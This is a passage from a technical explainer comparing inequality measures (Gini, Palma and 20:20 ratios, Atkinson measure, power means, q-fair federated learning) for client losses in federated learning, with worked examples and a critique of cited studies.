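Nakakita and colleagues combine both ratios in one formula, the relative unfairness index, which they designed as the basis for a training method. It divides the largest weighted average of the losses by the smallest:

R = max Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ / min Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the loss of client i. The weights aᵢ maximize the upper average, and the weights bᵢ minimize the lower one. Each set of weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Without other restrictions, the upper average would put all its weight on the worst-off client and the lower one on the best-off client, so R would be the largest loss divided by the smallest.

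The general definition allows many kinds of restriction, but a cap on each weight is enough to produce both ratios. No aᵢ may exceed 1 / (αn) and no bᵢ may exceed 1 / (βn), where n is the number of clients and α and β are fractions of the population. With ten clients and α = 0.2, the cap is 1 / 2. The average is largest when the two worst-off clients each get half the weight, so it equals the mean loss of the worst-off fifth. Similarly, β = 0.4 caps the weights at 1 / 4 and gives the mean loss of the four best-off clients.

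| α | β | Comparison | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | highest fifth with lowest fifth | 2.25 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | highest tenth with lowest 40% | 3.5 | 1.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | highest 40% with lowest tenth | 1.63 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | largest loss with smallest | 3.5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | largest loss with the mean | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The first row is the 20:20 ratio, which is the same whether we compare means or totals because the two groups are the same size. The second row is four times the Palma ratio, because the index compares means and the lower group has four times as many clients. Dividing the second row by 4 gives the Palma ratios of 0.875 and 0.43 again.

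Nakakita and colleagues set the Palma fractions to α = 0.1 and β = 0.4 in their main description, but reverse them in a later example. The main description is correct for the Palma ratio of losses. The mistake matters because reversing the fractions makes Model B look more unequal than Model A, as the third row shows.

Their experiments give an idea of the values to expect. They compared six training methods on standard image collections divided among 100 simulated clients. With α = β = 0.2, the ratio of the losses ranged from 2.5 to 8.0 for handwritten digits and from 1.2 to 2.3 for small colour photographs, so the values for Models A and B are not unusual.

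### Zero losses and small populations

Both ratios are undefined if the denominator is zero. For the 20:20 ratio, this happens when every client in the best-off fifth has zero loss, and for the Palma ratio when every client in the best-off 40% does. A logarithmic loss is zero only if the model gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1 on every example. An error rate is zero whenever the model makes no mistakes on a client's data, which can easily happen if the client has only a few examples. Nakakita and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the denominator is always positive.

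A denominator close to zero is a problem too. If the two best-off clients in Model B had losses of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the 20:20 ratio would jump from 6 to 60, although nobody would be worse off. The Palma ratio would rise only from 0.43 to 0.49, because its denominator also includes two clients with a loss of 1.2.

Utilities can cause the same trouble. In the Twitter data of Lazovich and colleagues, for example, some authors received no engagement. In the photograph experiment of Nakakita and colleagues, one method had an average accuracy of 35% for the best-off fifth of clients and zero, to four decimal places, for the worst-off fifth. The 20:20 ratio of those accuracies would be either undefined or in the thousands, while the ratio of the losses was only 1.6.

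In a small population, a fifth or a tenth of the clients may not be a whole number. One formula that Nakakita and colleagues give rounds each group's size down to a whole number. With fewer than five clients, a fifth rounds down to zero, and the 20:20 ratio becomes 0 / 0. With five to nine clients, the top tenth is empty, so its total loss is zero and the Palma ratio is 0, which is lower than the value for perfect equality.

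The version with capped weights avoids this. With four clients and α = 0.2, the cap is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, which has no effect because no weight can exceed 1. All the weight goes to the worst-off client, so the 20:20 ratio is defined, but it is now the largest loss divided by the smallest and no longer compares fifths of the population.

Rounding also matters in somewhat larger groups. If one of the clients with a loss of 0.8 leaves Model A, nine remain, and a fifth of nine is 1.8. Rounding down leaves one client at each end, and the 20:20 ratio rises from 2.25 to 2.8 / 0.8 = 3.5. With the capped weights, the second client in each group counts as 0.8 of a client. The upper total is then 2.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.44 and the lower total is 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44, so the ratio is 2.39.

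Counting fractions of clients also preserves replication invariance. If we replace each of the nine clients with ten copies, a fifth of the population is exactly 18 clients, and both methods give a ratio of 2.39. The rounded version therefore falls from 3.5 to 2.39 only because the population has grown, while the fractional version stays at 2.39.

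## The Atkinson measure and its inequality-aversion parameter

The Gini coefficient weights clients by rank, and the 20:20 and Palma ratios compare groups with fixed boundaries. Both approaches involve a judgement about whose losses matter most, but the user never has to state it. In *On the measurement of inequality*, Atkinson (1970) turned that judgement into a parameter the user must choose. Aaberge et al. (2017), in a tribute to Atkinson, credit the paper with changing how economists think about the subject and note that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently put forward similar ideas.

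### From welfare to an index

Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, sets out the derivation with an impartial judge who rates distributions of income. The judge converts each income into a contribution to welfare and averages the contributions. An extra dollar always adds something, but it adds less for a rich person than for a poor one. Atkinson used this formula for the average:

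W = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε) / (1−ε) if ε ≠ 1, and W = (1/n) Σᵢ ln xᵢ if ε = 1.

The parameter ε, which is zero or more, is the judge's inequality aversion. At ε = 0 the judge cares only about the mean.

The equal equivalent is the income that would give the same welfare as the actual distribution if everyone had it. For example, two people have incomes of 2 and 8, and ε is 1. The average of ln 2 and ln 8 is ln 4, so the judge thinks it just as good for both people to have 4. That would take a total of 8 instead of the actual 10. The Atkinson measure is the share of the total that the judge would give up to have the rest divided equally, which is 20% here.

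In general, the measure is 1 minus the equal equivalent divided by the mean μ. Solving the welfare formula for the equal equivalent gives

A = 1 − [(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / μ if ε ≠ 1, and

A = 1 − (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) / μ if ε = 1.

The expression in square brackets, with its outer exponent, is a power mean of order 1 − ε. It raises every value to the power 1 − ε, averages the results and then raises that average to the power 1/(1 − ε). Order 1 is the ordinary mean, order 0 is the geometric mean in the second formula, and order −1 is the harmonic mean.

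Dalton also started from welfare, but he compared amounts of welfare, so his ratio changed when everyone's income doubled. Atkinson compared incomes, so his measure is a relative index. If the incomes of 2 and 8 double, the equal equivalent is 8 and the mean is 10, so the measure is still 0.2. For any ε above 0, it also satisfies the strong version of the principle of transfers as long as all incomes are positive.

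Lazovich and colleagues rate the measure as hard to interpret, and a value of 0.25 does mean little to most people. Creedy offers two ways to interpret it. The first uses the equal equivalent, which is the mean times 1 − A. If the measure rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the mean must rise by about 7% for the judge to be indifferent. The second is to find the split of a cake between two people that gives the same value. At ε = 0.5, a value of 0.25 corresponds to one person getting 93% of the cake.

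### What happens as ε grows

For the incomes of 2 and 8, the measure is 0.1 at ε = 0.5, 0.2 at ε = 1 and 0.36 at ε = 2. It keeps rising with ε but stays below 0.6.

To see why, suppose ε is well above 1. The exponent 1 − ε is then a large negative number, so the smallest income contributes by far the largest term to the sum. The power mean cannot be lower than the smallest income, and it cannot be higher than the smallest income times n^(1/(ε−1)). That factor approaches 1 as ε grows, so the power mean approaches the smallest income and the measure approaches

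1 − (smallest value) / μ.

With incomes of 2 and 8, this is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The judge now cares only about the poorest person and would give up anything the others have above 2.

As ε goes to infinity, the measure approaches 1 only if the smallest value is zero. Lazovich and colleagues omit this condition when they write that the measure approaches 1 and that any unequal distribution then counts as more and more disparate. The error doesn't affect their results, because many Twitter authors received no engagement of a given type, so the smallest value was zero. It would mislead someone who used the measure on positive losses and expected every unequal model to end up near 1.

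### The measure applied to losses

Deng and colleagues use the same formula to define the Atkinson measure directly on non-negative losses. For the two models in the worked example, it gives the following values.

| ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0124 | 0.0115 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.161 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 0.400 |
| limit as ε → ∞ | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At ε = 1, for example, the geometric mean of the losses is 0.907 for Model A and 0.839 for Model B, and both ordinary means are 1. Because the Lorenz curves cross, the ranking can depend on ε, and it switches at about ε = 0.2. Above that value Model B looks more unequal, and by ε = 2 its Atkinson measure is nearly three times Model A's.

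Raising ε, which is meant to express greater aversion to inequality, therefore makes Model B look worse, even though Model A is the one that fails a client badly. Deng and colleagues write that a higher ε makes the measure more sensitive to the lower end of the income distribution. In a distribution of losses, the lower end holds the best-off clients, so they get the extra weight, as they do in the extended Gini family.

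The transfers that lowered the Gini equally in both models lower the Atkinson measure by different amounts. At ε = 1, moving 0.1 of loss from Model A's worst-off client to a client with a loss of 0.8 lowers the measure by 0.007. In Model B, moving 0.1 from a client with a loss of 1.2 to one of the two favoured clients lowers it by 0.027. The second reduction is almost four times as large, mainly because the transfer makes a very well-served client a little worse off.

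Applying the Atkinson formula to a "bad", such as pollution, creates a deeper problem than misplaced weight. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* (Maguire and Sheriff, 2011) points out that the result loses its meaning as a share that society would give up. Someone who dislikes inequality should accept a somewhat higher average of a bad in return for an equal distribution, so the equal equivalent should lie above the mean, but the Atkinson formula always puts it at or below the mean. For Model A at ε = 1, the formula treats equal losses of 0.907 as no better than the actual losses, although any sensible judge would prefer the equal losses because they are both lower on average and perfectly even.

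The usual requirements for an index don't rule out this problem. The Atkinson measure satisfies anonymity, replication invariance, scale invariance and the principle of transfers for losses, just as it does for incomes. *Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis* recommends the Atkinson measure over other indicators partly because it best satisfies such axioms, and partly because users can vary ε and break the result down by subgroup. These advantages don't show that the measure puts the weight on the people with the worst outcomes. Reversing the sign of the losses doesn't solve the problem, because the formula is generally undefined for negative numbers.

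### Does the relative unfairness index reproduce it?

Nakakita and colleagues say that their relative unfairness index can reproduce the Atkinson measure, which they write as 1 minus the ratio of the smallest loss to the mean loss. That is the formula for infinite inequality aversion. Their claim holds under only one of the two descriptions they give.

In the first case, the upper average can put all its weight on a single client, and the lower average weights all clients equally. The index is then the largest loss divided by the mean, which is 2.8 for Model A and 1.2 for Model B. No general formula converts these ratios into the Atkinson values of 0.2 and 0.8, because the largest loss and the mean don't determine the smallest loss.

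The second description sets α = 1 and β = 1/n, which gives the mean divided by the smallest loss, or 1.25 for Model A and 5 for Model B. One minus the reciprocal is 0.2 for Model A and 0.8 for Model B, so this version does reproduce the Atkinson measure. But the worst-off client's loss affects it only through the mean, and a developer could improve the score by making the best-off client worse off.

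The two descriptions therefore rank the models in opposite orders. The second appears in the same example that reverses the Palma fractions, so the example most likely swaps α and β throughout. If so, Nakakita and colleagues meant the largest loss divided by the mean in both descriptions. That ratio is more useful for finding badly served clients, but it isn't the Atkinson measure of the losses.

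### Power means that put the weight on large losses

The remedy is to keep Atkinson's method but use power means of order above 1. Raising losses to the power 2 or 3 makes large losses dominate the average, just as a negative power makes small ones dominate.

In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, Cousins (2021) calls a summary of how badly a population fares its "malfare", by analogy with welfare, and asks which formulas for it are reasonable. The requirements include anonymity, and that clients who fare equally under two models should not affect which model comes out ahead. Malfare must also rise if anyone's loss rises, double if every loss doubles, and equal 1 if every loss is 1. Only the power means satisfy all of these conditions and continuity.

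Under the principle of transfers, an equalising transfer must not lower welfare or raise malfare. The order must therefore be 1 or less for utilities and 1 or more for losses, so only the ordinary mean qualifies for both. The Atkinson measure suits utilities because ε is never negative, which limits it to orders of 1 or less. Cousins also shows that minimising malfare is generally a different problem from converting losses to utilities and maximising welfare.

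Dividing the power mean by the ordinary mean gives a relative index that equals 1 when all losses are equal. At order 2, the power mean is the square root of the average squared loss, which is √1.36 ≈ 1.17 for Model A and √1.16 ≈ 1.08 for Model B.

| Order | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| limit as the order → ∞ | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Model A is now more unequal than Model B at every order in the table, and the numbers can be interpreted sensibly again. Someone who uses order 2 would accept equal losses 17% above the current mean to remove the inequality in Model A, but only 8% above it for Model B. In the limit, the index is the largest loss divided by the mean, which is the quantity in Nakakita and colleagues' first description.

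Order 2 is a mild choice. It depends only on the mean and the variance, so it reacts equally to a client far above the mean and one equally far below it. For example, the earlier model with nine losses of 0.9 and one of 1.9 has a mirror image with nine losses of 1.1 and one of 0.1. No Gini coefficient of the higher-order family distinguishes the two, and neither does order 2, which gives both 1.04. At order 3, the first model scores 1.10 and its mirror image 1.06, so the model that fails one client is rated more unequal, as it should be for someone worried about failures.

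Researchers who study physical burdens have made a similar correction. *Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States* (2024) measures how far a city's residents must walk to a supermarket, using the Kolm-Pollak equal equivalent, an absolute counterpart to Atkinson's. Longer distances are worse, so the study sets the aversion parameter to −1. The equal equivalent is then never below the mean distance, and long walks raise it most.

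### The relation to generalised entropy

The generalised entropy indices, a family that economists also use for incomes, contain the same information in another form. The index of order r, for r other than 0 and 1, is

GE(r) = [(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ)^r − 1] / (r(r − 1)).

The generalized entropy index of order r contains the same sum as the power mean in the Atkinson measure. When r = 1 − ε, each index can therefore be calculated from the other, and both rank any set of models in the same order. The index of order 2, which Speicher and colleagues used for their two classifiers, is half the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. It is 0.18 for Model A and 0.08 for Model B.

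The entropy form is useful for subgroups because the total splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. The total Atkinson measure is not the sum of the subgroup measures, although Lazovich and colleagues write that it is. Model B's two favoured clients have equal losses, and so do the other eight, so the Atkinson measure of each group is 0. For all ten clients at ε = 1 it is 0.161, all from the difference between the groups.

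### The q-fair objective

In federated learning, power means of losses were in use as a training target before Cousins wrote about malfare. Li and colleagues took the idea from wireless networks, where engineers divide a scarce resource such as transmission time among many users. Their method, q-fair federated learning, trains a model to minimise

Σₖ pₖ Fₖ^(q+1) / (q + 1),

where Fₖ is the loss of client k, pₖ is its fixed weight and q is a parameter of zero or more. Setting q = 0 gives the ordinary weighted mean. If q is very large, the worst-off client's loss dominates the sum, and the method comes close to minimising the largest loss.

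For a given q, minimising this sum is the same as minimising the power mean of order q + 1, because taking a root does not change how models rank. With equal weights and q = 1, the objective is 0.68 for Model A and 0.58 for Model B, so Model B ranks first.

*Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) explains the link to α-fairness, the engineers' formula, which has the same form as Atkinson's welfare function with α in place of ε. Li and colleagues replaced utilities with losses and set α = −q. In Atkinson's terms, q-fair learning uses a negative inequality aversion, which is the correct sign for losses but would mean a preference for inequality if the values were incomes.

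During training, client k's gradient is weighted in proportion to pₖFₖ^q, so a larger q shifts weight towards clients with higher losses. With equal pₖ, the worst-off client in Model A has 10% of the total weight at q = 0, 28% at q = 1, 58% at q = 2 and 98% at q = 5. When q > 0, its weight falls as its loss falls.

The fixed weights can cancel much of this effect. Li and colleagues allow the fixed weight pₖ to be the client's share of the data. If the worst-off client has 10 examples and the others have 1,000 each, its share of the weight is 0.4% at q = 1 and still only 37% at q = 5. A developer who wants every client to count equally has to set equal weights as well as a positive q.

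The q-fair objective is not an inequality index, because it also falls when all losses fall by the same proportion. The power mean of order q + 1 equals the mean loss times the relative index in the table above, so a model can score better by lowering either the mean loss or the index.

### Why one zero can decide the result

If ε is 1 or more, a single zero value makes the Atkinson measure equal 1, however many other clients there are. At ε = 1, the formula multiplies all the values together, so one zero makes the product zero. When ε is above 1, the formula raises each value to a negative power. A value close to zero then contributes a very large term, and the power mean approaches zero as that value does. Cousins uses this limit to define the power mean for lists that contain zeros.

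This result can be defended for incomes as a strong view about destitution, but it is absurd for losses. Suppose nine clients each have a loss of 1 and a tenth client has a loss of 0. At ε = 1, the measure is at its maximum because the model serves one client perfectly. With ε below 1, the zero adds nothing to the sum, and the measure is 0.1 at ε = 0.5. But it rises steeply as ε approaches 1, and is already 0.61 at ε = 0.9.

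Adding a small constant to every loss avoids the zero, but the result then depends heavily on the constant. In this example at ε = 1, adding 0.001 gives 0.44 and adding 0.000001 gives 0.72. Power means of order 1 or more don't have this problem. Cousins shows that if no client's loss changes by more than some amount, the power mean cannot change by more than that amount, so adding 0.001 to every loss raises the power mean by at most 0.001.

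### Choosing the parameter

Many users choose ε = 0.5, which is the default in the R function that R-bloggers' *What is the Atkinson index?* (2021) demonstrates. Lazovich and colleagues chose it because it distinguished well between types of engagement and was numerically stable. Because their data contained many zeros, any ε of 1 or more would have given every type of engagement a score of exactly 1.

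Atkinson proposed choosing ε on ethical grounds, using a thought experiment about a leaky bucket. Someone carries a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one, some of it leaks out on the way, and a judge decides how large a leak would still leave the transfer worthwhile. If the richer person has twice the income of the poorer, the judge is indifferent when 2^(−ε) of the dollar arrives. Creedy calculates that a judge with ε = 1 would tolerate losing 50 cents and one with ε = 0.2 would tolerate losing 13. At the popular value of 0.5, the tolerable leak is 29 cents.

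People may well disagree about the leak, and Maguire and Sheriff note that it is common to report results for several values of ε. Creedy recalls that the ranking in Atkinson's own comparison of countries varied substantially as ε increased. For estimates from a sample, Deng and colleagues construct confidence bounds that hold for all values of ε at once, which removes one temptation to pick a convenient value afterwards.

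The bucket also works for losses if we ask how much extra loss is acceptable. Suppose we can take a small amount off the loss of 2.8 in Model A by adding to a loss of 0.8. For a power mean of order q + 1, the break-even addition is 3.5^q times the reduction, because 2.8 is 3.5 times 0.8. At q = 1 we would add up to 3.5 units of loss to the better-off client for each unit removed from the worst-off, and at q = 2 up to 12.25. A developer who thinks no one should accept more than two units for one would need a q of about 0.55.

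## When the indices rank two models differently

Models A and B have the same mean loss, but the four indices split evenly on which model spreads that loss more equally.

| Index, applied to losses | Model A | Model B | More equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.18 | 0.16 | B |
| Palma ratio | 0.875 | 0.43 | B |
| 20:20 ratio | 2.25 | 6 | A |
| Atkinson measure, ε = 1 | 0.093 | 0.161 | A |

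Model A's inequality is concentrated at the top of its loss distribution and Model B's at the bottom, so which model scores as more unequal depends on how strongly the index responds to each end.

### Which clients decide each result

The Palma ratio depends mostly on the worst-off client here. The worst-off client bears 28% of the total loss under Model A and 12% under Model B, so the numerators differ by a factor of 2.3. The four best-off clients bear 32% under Model A and 28% under Model B, so the denominators are almost the same.

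The 20:20 ratio is higher for Model B because Model B's best-off fifth bears so little of the loss. The worst-off fifth bears 36% of the loss under Model A and 24% under Model B, while the best-off fifth bears 16% and 4%. Both shares are 12 percentage points lower under Model B, but the ratio depends on proportional changes. The worst-off fifth's share falls by a third and the best-off fifth's share falls by three quarters, so the ratio rises from 2.25 under Model A to 6 under Model B.

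The Atkinson measure at ε = 1 is based on the logarithms of the losses. The logarithm is 0 for the mean loss of 1, 1.03 for the loss of 2.8, and −1.61 for the loss of 0.2. On this scale, each of Model B's two favoured clients is further from the mean than Model A's badly served client.

The differences between the two models at the lower and upper ends nearly cancel in the Gini coefficient. Model A's Lorenz curve is above Model B's up to the fifth client and below it afterwards. The area between the curves is 0.03 in the lower half and 0.04 in the upper half, and the Gini coefficients differ by twice the net area, or 0.02. A small change would remove this difference: if 0.2 of the loss of Model A's worst-off client were spread equally over the other nine, leaving that client with a loss of 2.6, both models would have a Gini of 0.16.

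### Three transfers in one list

Models A and B differ in several ways at once, so this example changes one thing at a time. Ten clients have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9, again with a mean of 1. We move 0.1 of loss from one client to the client two places lower in the ranking, separately at the top, in the middle and at the bottom of the list.

| Index | Before | Top: from 1.9 to 1.5 | Middle: from 1.3 to 0.9 | Bottom: from 0.5 to 0.1 |
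|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.330 | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| Palma ratio | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 20:20 ratio | 9 | 8.75 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Atkinson measure, ε = 1 | 0.2386 | 0.2378 | 0.2367 | 0.2020 |
| Power mean of order 3, divided by the mean | 1.258 | 1.251 | 1.254 | 1.257 |

The Gini falls by the same amount each time, because every transfer spans two ranks. The transfer in the middle changes neither ratio. The transfer at the bottom also leaves the Palma ratio unchanged, since both clients belong to the best-off 40%, but it lowers the 20:20 ratio by a fifth, because the total for the two best-off clients rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

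The Atkinson measure falls about 46 times as much for the transfer at the bottom as for the one at the top, whereas the power mean of order 3 falls nearly six times as much for the transfer at the top.

Economists usually want an income index to respond most to changes among the lowest incomes. In *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, Schwartz and Winship compare two transfers of $5,000: one from someone with $125,000 to someone with $100,000, and one from someone with $25,000 to someone with nothing. The principle of diminishing transfers requires the second to reduce inequality more, although the gap between giver and receiver is the same. The Atkinson measure satisfies this principle and the Gini does not. Schwartz and Winship add that the principle is debatable for quantities other than income.

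For losses, the opposite requirement, a principle of increasing transfers, makes more sense if the concern is badly served clients. Under this principle, moving loss from a client with 1.9 to one with 1.5 must lower the index more than moving the same amount from a client with 0.5 to one with 0.1.

Power means of order above 2 satisfy the principle of increasing transfers. For order r, the effect of a small transfer from a client with loss y to one with loss x is proportional to y^(r−1) − x^(r−1). At order 2 this is the gap, y − x, so the three transfers in the table count equally. Between orders 1 and 2, equal gaps count for more among low losses, as they do with the Atkinson measure. The objective of q-fair federated learning corresponds to order q + 1, so with q = 0.5 the transfer at the bottom of the list lowers the objective about two and a half times as much as the one at the top. A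 developer who wants equal gaps to count for more among the worst-off clients needs a q above 1.

### When the indices must agree

The choice of index hardly matters when one model's loss distribution Lorenz-dominates the other's, meaning that its Lorenz curve is nowhere below the other's and somewhere above it. Atkinson proved in 1970 that, when two income distributions have the same mean, the dominant one gives at least as much welfare under every welfare function that sums the same concave function of each person's income. A function is concave if each extra dollar adds no more than the one before. *Notes on the measurement of inequality* (Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett, 1973) showed that the result also holds for welfare functions that are not sums of this kind, as long as they satisfy the principle of transfers.

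For inequality indices, the theorem has two halves:

- If one Lorenz curve is nowhere below another, every relative index that satisfies anonymity, replication invariance and the principle of transfers rates the first distribution as at least as equal.
- If the curves cross, at least two such indices rank the distributions in opposite orders.

The agreement comes from a chain of transfers. Suppose three clients have losses of 1, 2 and 6 under one model and 2, 3 and 4 under another. Both totals are 9. The running totals are 1, 3 and 9 for the first model and 2, 5 and 9 for the second, so the second model's curve is higher. The lowest client, and the lowest two together, have less loss under the first model, so the highest client must have more.

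We can therefore get from the first list to the second by moving loss from clients with more to clients with less. Moving 1 from the client with 6 to the client with 2 gives 1, 3 and 5. Moving another 1 from the same client to the client with 1 gives 2, 3 and 4. Both transfers are equalising, so an index that satisfies the principle of transfers cannot rise at either step. The same method works for longer lists. Each transfer can bring at least one client to its target loss, so n clients need at most n − 1 transfers.

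The other requirements extend the result to populations that differ in size or mean. Replication invariance lets us copy each population until both have the same number of clients. Scale invariance lets us divide every loss by its model's mean. Schwartz and Winship point out that accepting all these requirements amounts to accepting Lorenz dominance as the test of greater equality.

Cowell sums up the result by saying that the indices "go the same way". An index that satisfies the strong version of the principle of transfers must be strictly lower for the dominant distribution. The 20:20 and Palma ratios satisfy only the weak version, so either ratio may be the same for both distributions, as was often the case in the table of transfers.

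The theorem does not cover some measures, such as the standard deviation of the logarithms, which can rise after an equalising transfer even though it might seem natural for losses that vary over several orders of magnitude. Schwartz and Winship imagine nine people with $1 each and one with $1 million. If the millionaire gives half the money to one of the others, the standard deviation of the logarithms (to base 10) rises from 1.80 to 2.28, although the new Lorenz curve is no lower at any point.

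*Measuring inequality and social stratification with Lorenz curvature* (2026) proposes a family of indices based on how sharply the Lorenz curve bends. A transfer within the middle class may leave such an index unchanged. For some values of a parameter that penalises division into separate strata, an equalising transfer does not always lower the index. Anyone relying on the theorem therefore needs to check first that a new index satisfies the principle of transfers.

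### When the Lorenz curves cross

Two simple indices show why crossing Lorenz curves produce disagreement. At any fixed fraction p, the distance from the diagonal down to the Lorenz curve is a relative index. It is 0 when all losses are equal, and an equalising transfer cannot raise it because such a transfer never lowers the curve.

At p = 0.2 this distance is 0.04 for Model A and 0.16 for Model B, so Model A looks more equal. At p = 0.9 it is 0.18 for Model A and 0.02 for Model B, so Model B looks more equal. Adding a tenth of the Gini coefficient to each distance makes both indices satisfy the strong version of the principle. The values become 0.058 and 0.176 at p = 0.2, and 0.198 and 0.036 at p = 0.9, so the indices still disagree. We can construct two such indices for any pair of models whose Lorenz curves cross by choosing one point on each side of a crossing and adding a small enough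 multiple of the Gini coefficient to the distance at each point.

Two indices of this kind can therefore disagree only if the curves cross. But the curves may cross even when two indices agree, and a third index might then reverse the order.

Lorenz curves for income often cross. Schwartz and Winship compared the curves of 12 countries around 1950, using data collected by Simon Kuznets. Of the 66 pairs, 50 crossed, some more than once, so Lorenz dominance could rank only 16. For one of the crossing pairs, the indices disagree in the same way as they do for Models A and B. The ratios below are derived from the income shares that Schwartz and Winship published, and they calculated the other two indices themselves.

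| | India, 1950 | Sweden, 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Income share of the poorest fifth | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Income share of the richest tenth | 43.1% | 30.3% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.451 | 0.425 |
| Palma ratio | 2.53 | 2.37 |
| 20:20 ratio | 7.1 | 14.6 |
| Atkinson measure, ε = 1 | 0.295 | 0.303 |

India, like Model A, has a very large share at the top, and Sweden, like Model B, has a very small share at the bottom. India has the higher Gini and Palma ratio, while Sweden has the higher 20:20 ratio and Atkinson measure.

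When two models' Lorenz curves cross, indices can disagree about which is more unequal, but they don't have to. The Gini and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) ranked 56 of the 66 pairs the same way. Both satisfy the principle of transfers, so they had to agree on the 16 pairs where one Lorenz curve dominates the other. They also agreed on 40 of the 50 pairs whose curves cross.

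### A further requirement that settles some crossings

In *More on the measurement of inequality*, written in 1973, Atkinson (2008) considered which comparisons remain possible when Lorenz curves cross. He used third-order stochastic dominance, which restricts the welfare functions to a smaller class, roughly those that satisfy the principle of diminishing transfers.

For losses we can reverse the idea and keep only indices that satisfy the principle of increasing transfers. This gives a simple test for additive indices, which add up the same function of each client's loss relative to the mean, or rank models in the same order as such a sum. For a given threshold, we square the amount by which each client's loss exceeds it, ignoring clients below the threshold, and add up the squares. If two models have the same mean loss and one model's sum is at least as large as the other's at every threshold,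 then every additive index that satisfies both principles rates that model as at least as unequal, because any function these indices can use is a combination of such squares, except for a part that depends only on the mean.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.10 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 1.69 | 0 |

Model A has the larger sum at every threshold below 2.8, including those between the rows, and both sums are zero from 2.8 on. So a developer who accepts the principle of increasing transfers doesn't need to choose an exact order for the power mean. Model B is more equal under every order from 2 upwards, even though the Lorenz curves cross.

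The principle of diminishing transfers would not settle how to rank Models A and B. The Atkinson measure satisfies the principle for every ε above 0, but its ranking of the two models reverses at about ε = 0.2.

### Six training methods and one reversal

The indices can disagree in the same way about real models, though perhaps less often than about invented ones. Nakakita and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient and the 20:20 ratio of the client losses for each of their six federated training methods, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

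They divided each collection among 100 simulated clients. For each of the ten classes, they drew the clients' shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, which produces very uneven shares, so one client might have many 3s and hardly any 7s. Each client used 80% of its images for training and kept 20% for measuring accuracy and loss. They trained a small neural network with 50 hidden units for 100 rounds. Under every method except SAFL, clients made five passes over their own data in each round.

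The six methods had different aims:

- FedAvg and Scaffold try to lower the average loss.
- SAFL, DRFA and Scaff-PD try to lower the average loss of the worst-off fifth of clients.
- Scaff-PD-IA, the method that Nakakita and colleagues propose, also takes the losses of the best-off fifth into account, in order to bring the two groups closer together.

The results for the digits were as follows. The worst-off fifth in the accuracy column consists of the clients with the lowest accuracy.

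| Method | Mean accuracy | Accuracy of the worst-off fifth | 20:20 ratio of losses | Gini of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.8% | 42.4% | 7.966 | 0.3496 |
| Scaffold | 74.3% | 60.3% | 3.154 | 0.2047 |
| SAFL | 89.8% | 83.0% | 2.992 | 0.2084 |
| DRFA | 89.7% | 82.7% | 4.378 | 0.2520 |
| Scaff-PD | 88.4% | 82.0% | 2.567 | 0.1870 |
| Scaff-PD-IA | 90.1% | 84.8% | 2.483 | 0.1802 |

The six methods form 15 pairs, and the Gini coefficient and 20:20 ratio rank 14 of them the same way. In the remaining pair, SAFL has the lower 20:20 ratio (2.992 against 3.154) but Scaffold has the lower Gini coefficient (0.2047 against 0.2084), so by the theorem their Lorenz curves must cross. On the photographs, the two indices rank the methods in the same order, with SAFL and Scaff-PD tied on both.

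The single reversal deserves little weight. SAFL's ratio is about 5% lower than Scaffold's, and its Gini coefficient is about 2% higher. The published results give one value for each method, with no margin of error. Another random division of the digits could easily remove the disagreement or produce a different one.

Scaff-PD-IA has both a lower ratio and a lower Gini than Scaffold, yet their Lorenz curves cross. Nakakita and colleagues note that Scaffold's curve is higher near the right-hand end, where the worst-off clients are, and far lower near the left-hand end. A few of the worst-off clients therefore bear a smaller share of the total loss under Scaffold. An index based only on those clients' share would favour Scaffold, although Scaffold's accuracy is much worse both on average and for the worst-off fifth.

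### Broad agreement on Twitter

The largest comparison of the indices concerns attention, which is a benefit rather than a loss. Lazovich and colleagues counted six types of engagement with tweets that more than 100 million authors posted in August 2021: impressions, profile clicks, likes, retweets, replies and quote tweets. An impression required at least half of a tweet to be visible for at least half a second. The study included authors who received no engagement if they had at least one follower and Twitter had selected at least one of their tweets for display.

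The indices, including the Gini, the Atkinson measure at ε = 0.5 and the top 1% of authors' share of engagement, mostly put the six types of engagement in the same order, from profile clicks (most equal) to quote tweets (least equal). The differences were unlikely to be due to chance, since resampling the authors hardly changed the values.

The indices probably agree here largely because the data are so extreme. Every type of engagement had a Gini above 0.95, and the top 1% of authors always received more than 70% of the total. When nearly everything goes to a small group, most indices mainly reflect the size of that group's share. Client losses are usually much more even (the highest Gini in the digit experiment was 0.35), so differences in the middle and at the bottom can matter more.

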